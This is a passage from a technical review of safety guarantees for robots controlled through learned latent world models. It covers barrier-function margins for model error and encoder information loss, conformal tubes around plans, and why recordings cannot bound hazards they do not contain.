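where α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, a score of 1 can fall to 0.9 in one step, but a score that starts at zero or above never becomes negative in the model.

The real system may move differently. To measure the difference, start from a real state x and compare two results. One comes from letting the real system move and then encoding its new state, the other from encoding x and letting the latent model move. Let e be the largest distance between the two results over all real states in the region of interest. If b changes by at most M per unit of latent distance, the real next latent state z' satisfies

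b(z') ≥ (1−α) b(z) − Me

If b starts at or above −Me/α, it can therefore never fall below that level. For M = 1, e = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the level is −0.1. From there, the model predicts a rise to at least −0.09, and the error can lower b by at most Me = 0.01, back to −0.1.

The proof still holds if every latent state with b ≥ −0.1 is safe, not only those with b ≥ 0. The barrier therefore needs a margin of Me/α, which is proportional to the model's error. A larger α reduces the margin but requires the controller to recover faster when b is negative.

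The error e is hard to find because it is the largest error over all states in the region, including states that nobody has recorded. For the Dubins car, it would include the imagined jump out of the purple rectangle, and the required margin would probably be too large for any useful barrier. Held-out recordings cannot establish e, just as they cannot establish the one-step error in the textbook bound. Lutkus and colleagues train their model to reduce an average error, not the largest one. Someone with the true equations could try to bound e, but nobody has those equations for a bag of Skittles. The equations do exist for Lutkus and colleagues' first example, a simulated cart and pole whose four state variables they compress to two. They use the latent space mainly to reduce the computation that verification requires.

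### A margin for what the encoder merges

Even a perfect latent model does not help if the encoder maps a safe and an unsafe situation to the same latent state. Lutkus and colleagues therefore count a latent state as safe only if no unsafe real state maps to it. If the encoder leaves information about a hazard out of every latent state, no latent state meets this condition and their theorem does not apply.

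*Latent Safety Filters* turns the missing information into a second margin. The set of real states that share a latent state z is called its fiber. Let s(x) be the true safety of a real state x, negative in failure, and choose a reference state x_z on each fiber. The fiber defect is the most that safety can fall between the reference and any other state on the fiber that the system can reach:

D(z) = max over reachable x on the fiber of [s(x_z) − s(x)]

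If the barrier never exceeds the reference state's true safety, then s(x) ≥ b(z) − D(z).

The paper gives an example with one observed number, which stays at 0.5, and one hidden number, w, which behaves like heat. It rises at a rate of 0.5 and cools at a rate of a × w. It starts no higher than 0.8 and approaches 0.5/a over time. True safety is 0.5 − 0.5w, and the barrier, which uses w = 0 as the reference, is 0.5.

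| Cooling rate a | Limit on w | Fiber defect | Guaranteed safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | None | Infinite | None |

The barrier is 0.5 in every row, and the latent model predicts the observed number perfectly, so e is zero. Only the fiber defect distinguishes the first row from the last.

The two margins are added together. If a = 0.8 and the latent model also requires a margin of 0.1, a designer would have to subtract 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 from the barrier and check that the controller can still satisfy the barrier condition.

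If a is negative, the hidden number grows by itself. The paper proves that no latent certificate exists for such a system, because the hidden part does not affect z, is unstable, and can lower safety without limit. A monitor that uses only latent states and actions cannot detect the failure either, because a safe run and a failing run can produce identical sequences of latent states and actions. An encoder that drops a pole's tilt, as in the earlier example from Toso and colleagues, causes the same problem if safety depends on the tilt. If the hidden part can lower safety only by a limited amount, a cautious certificate is still possible.

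In a simulated cart-and-pole system, for example, an encoder keeps only the pole's angle and rotation speed. The cart fails if it moves more than two metres from the centre of its track. In two runs with identical pole movements, one cart started at rest in the centre and the other started 1.5 metres to one side, moving at half a metre per second. The first cart left the track after 9.0 seconds and the second left the opposite end after 1.8 seconds, although their latent states had been the same throughout.

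The researchers then trained 30 ordinary encoders and 30 with an extra loss that made the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. The average latent model error was lower for the ordinary encoders (0.96 versus 1.29), even though the others were better. The estimated fiber defect ranked the two groups correctly, with a median of 0.80 for the ordinary encoders and 0.03 for the others.

Subtracting both margins left the barrier some range for 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra loss, but for none of the 29 ordinary encoders in the comparison. The first count depends on the barrier's rate α, which can exceed 1 in this continuous-time system. It was 29 at α = 4 but only 3 at α = 1. The cart usually stayed on the track even without a guarantee, as 59 of the 60 encoders kept it there.

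These figures do not certify the 29 encoders, because the researchers estimated both margins from samples. They also used the true state, which they gave the encoders directly instead of images. If safety is only a label of 0 or 1, a single fiber containing both a safe and an unsafe state can make the defect 1, so Mootz and colleagues count the overlap instead.

### A tube around the plan

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, seek a probabilistic guarantee for a robot that works from images. Their method, SLS², plans the robot's actions itself instead of filtering another controller's proposals:

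1. A network predicts an ellipsoid for the world model's error at each latent state and action. Conformal prediction scales the ellipsoids using held-out transitions.
2. The planner finds a path and a rule for correcting deviations from it. It then computes a tube around the path that should contain every latent state the errors could lead to.
3. The planner accepts only paths whose whole tube satisfies a learned safety classifier and stays in the region that contains most of the calibration data.

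The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the latent states and actions stay inside their tubes for all T steps of the plan. The method achieves this by dividing δ equally among the steps. For example, with δ = 5% and T = 15, each step has an error rate of 0.33%, which requires at least 299 calibration transitions. With fewer, conformal prediction returns an infinitely large ellipsoid.

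The theorem relies on three assumptions:

- The errors during operation are exchangeable with the calibration errors. Nath and colleagues collect calibration data with varied starting states and goals to make this plausible, but the robot's own plans may still lead to different errors.
- The error sets used in planning contain the calibrated sets at the states the robot actually visits. The planner computes them along the intended path, which the robot may not follow exactly.
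- The correction rule works for every error in those sets. The planner derives it from a linear approximation of the latent dynamics.

The theorem's guarantee also covers only the latent space. Whether a real rope avoids a real obstacle depends on the encoder and the safety classifier as well. Nath and colleagues calibrate the classifier separately on images that violate the constraint, and the δ in the theorem does not include the classifier's errors.

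In simulation, they tested three constraints: a permitted range for a joint angle, a maximum height for a gripper holding a cube, and an obstacle that a rope held by two arms had to avoid. Each entry in the table is the share of about 35 runs that had no violation.

| Controller | Joint angle | Gripper height | Rope and obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner without constraints | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Same planner with LatentSafe | 100% | 0% | 37% |
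| Constraints without tubes | 100% | 31% | 69% |
| SLS² | 100% | 94% | 100% |

The tubes made a large difference in the second and third tasks but were unnecessary in the first. SLS² reached the goal in 89% of the rope runs and at least 97% of the others. Still, 35 runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 8%, at 95% confidence. The comparison does not include UNISafe, and the tests on real arms used only the planner without safety constraints. SLS² takes 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per decision on a high-end graphics card.

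### Hazards that no recording contains

None of these results covers a hazard absent from the calibration data without a further assumption.

| Result | What it limits | Does it cover absent hazards? |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of Seo and colleagues | False alarms on familiar trajectories | No |
| Adaptive radius in *When World Models Lie* | How often prediction errors exceed the radius | It counts their prediction errors, but does not limit accidents |
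| Hazard calibration of Mootz and colleagues | The chance of accepting a hazard | Only if they are exchangeable with the recorded hazards |
| Margin of Lutkus and colleagues | How far the barrier score can fall | Yes, if e and the safe set are also correct for them |
| Fiber defect in *Latent Safety Filters* | How far true safety can fall below the barrier | Yes, if the safety score and reachable states include them |
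| Tube of Nath and colleagues | Departures from the planned tube | Only if the errors stay exchangeable and the classifier recognises the hazard |

Exchangeability gives a limited guarantee about unseen hazards. Suppose a new run is exchangeable with 720 recordings, the number in the Jenga dataset. The chance that a particular kind of collapse occurs in the new run but in none of the recordings is then at most 1 in 721, because if exactly one of the 721 runs contains it, each run is equally likely to be that one. But a tower can collapse in many ways, and these small chances add up. The bound also no longer holds once a filter or a new operator changes how the robot moves.

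Without exchangeability or some other assumption, recordings cannot provide a useful bound. The two worlds in the earlier example have identical recordings, so a method that uses only those recordings must give the same bound on the risk of the unrecorded push in both. The push always topples the tower in one of them, so the only bound valid in both worlds is 100%.

With enough recordings, an engineer could bound Lutkus and colleagues' e over a whole region by assuming a limit on how quickly the model's error can change between similar situations. For example, if the error is 0.01 at a recorded state and can rise by at most 2 per unit of distance, it is at most 0.11 at a distance of 0.05. The limit of 2 would have to come from knowledge of the physics, because the error could change faster between recorded states without the recordings showing it, such as when a block suddenly slips.

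The number of recordings also grows quickly with the number of state variables. A grid with ten values per variable has 10,000 points for a cart and pole, which has four variables, and a trillion for the simulated drone in the UPSi tests, which has 12.
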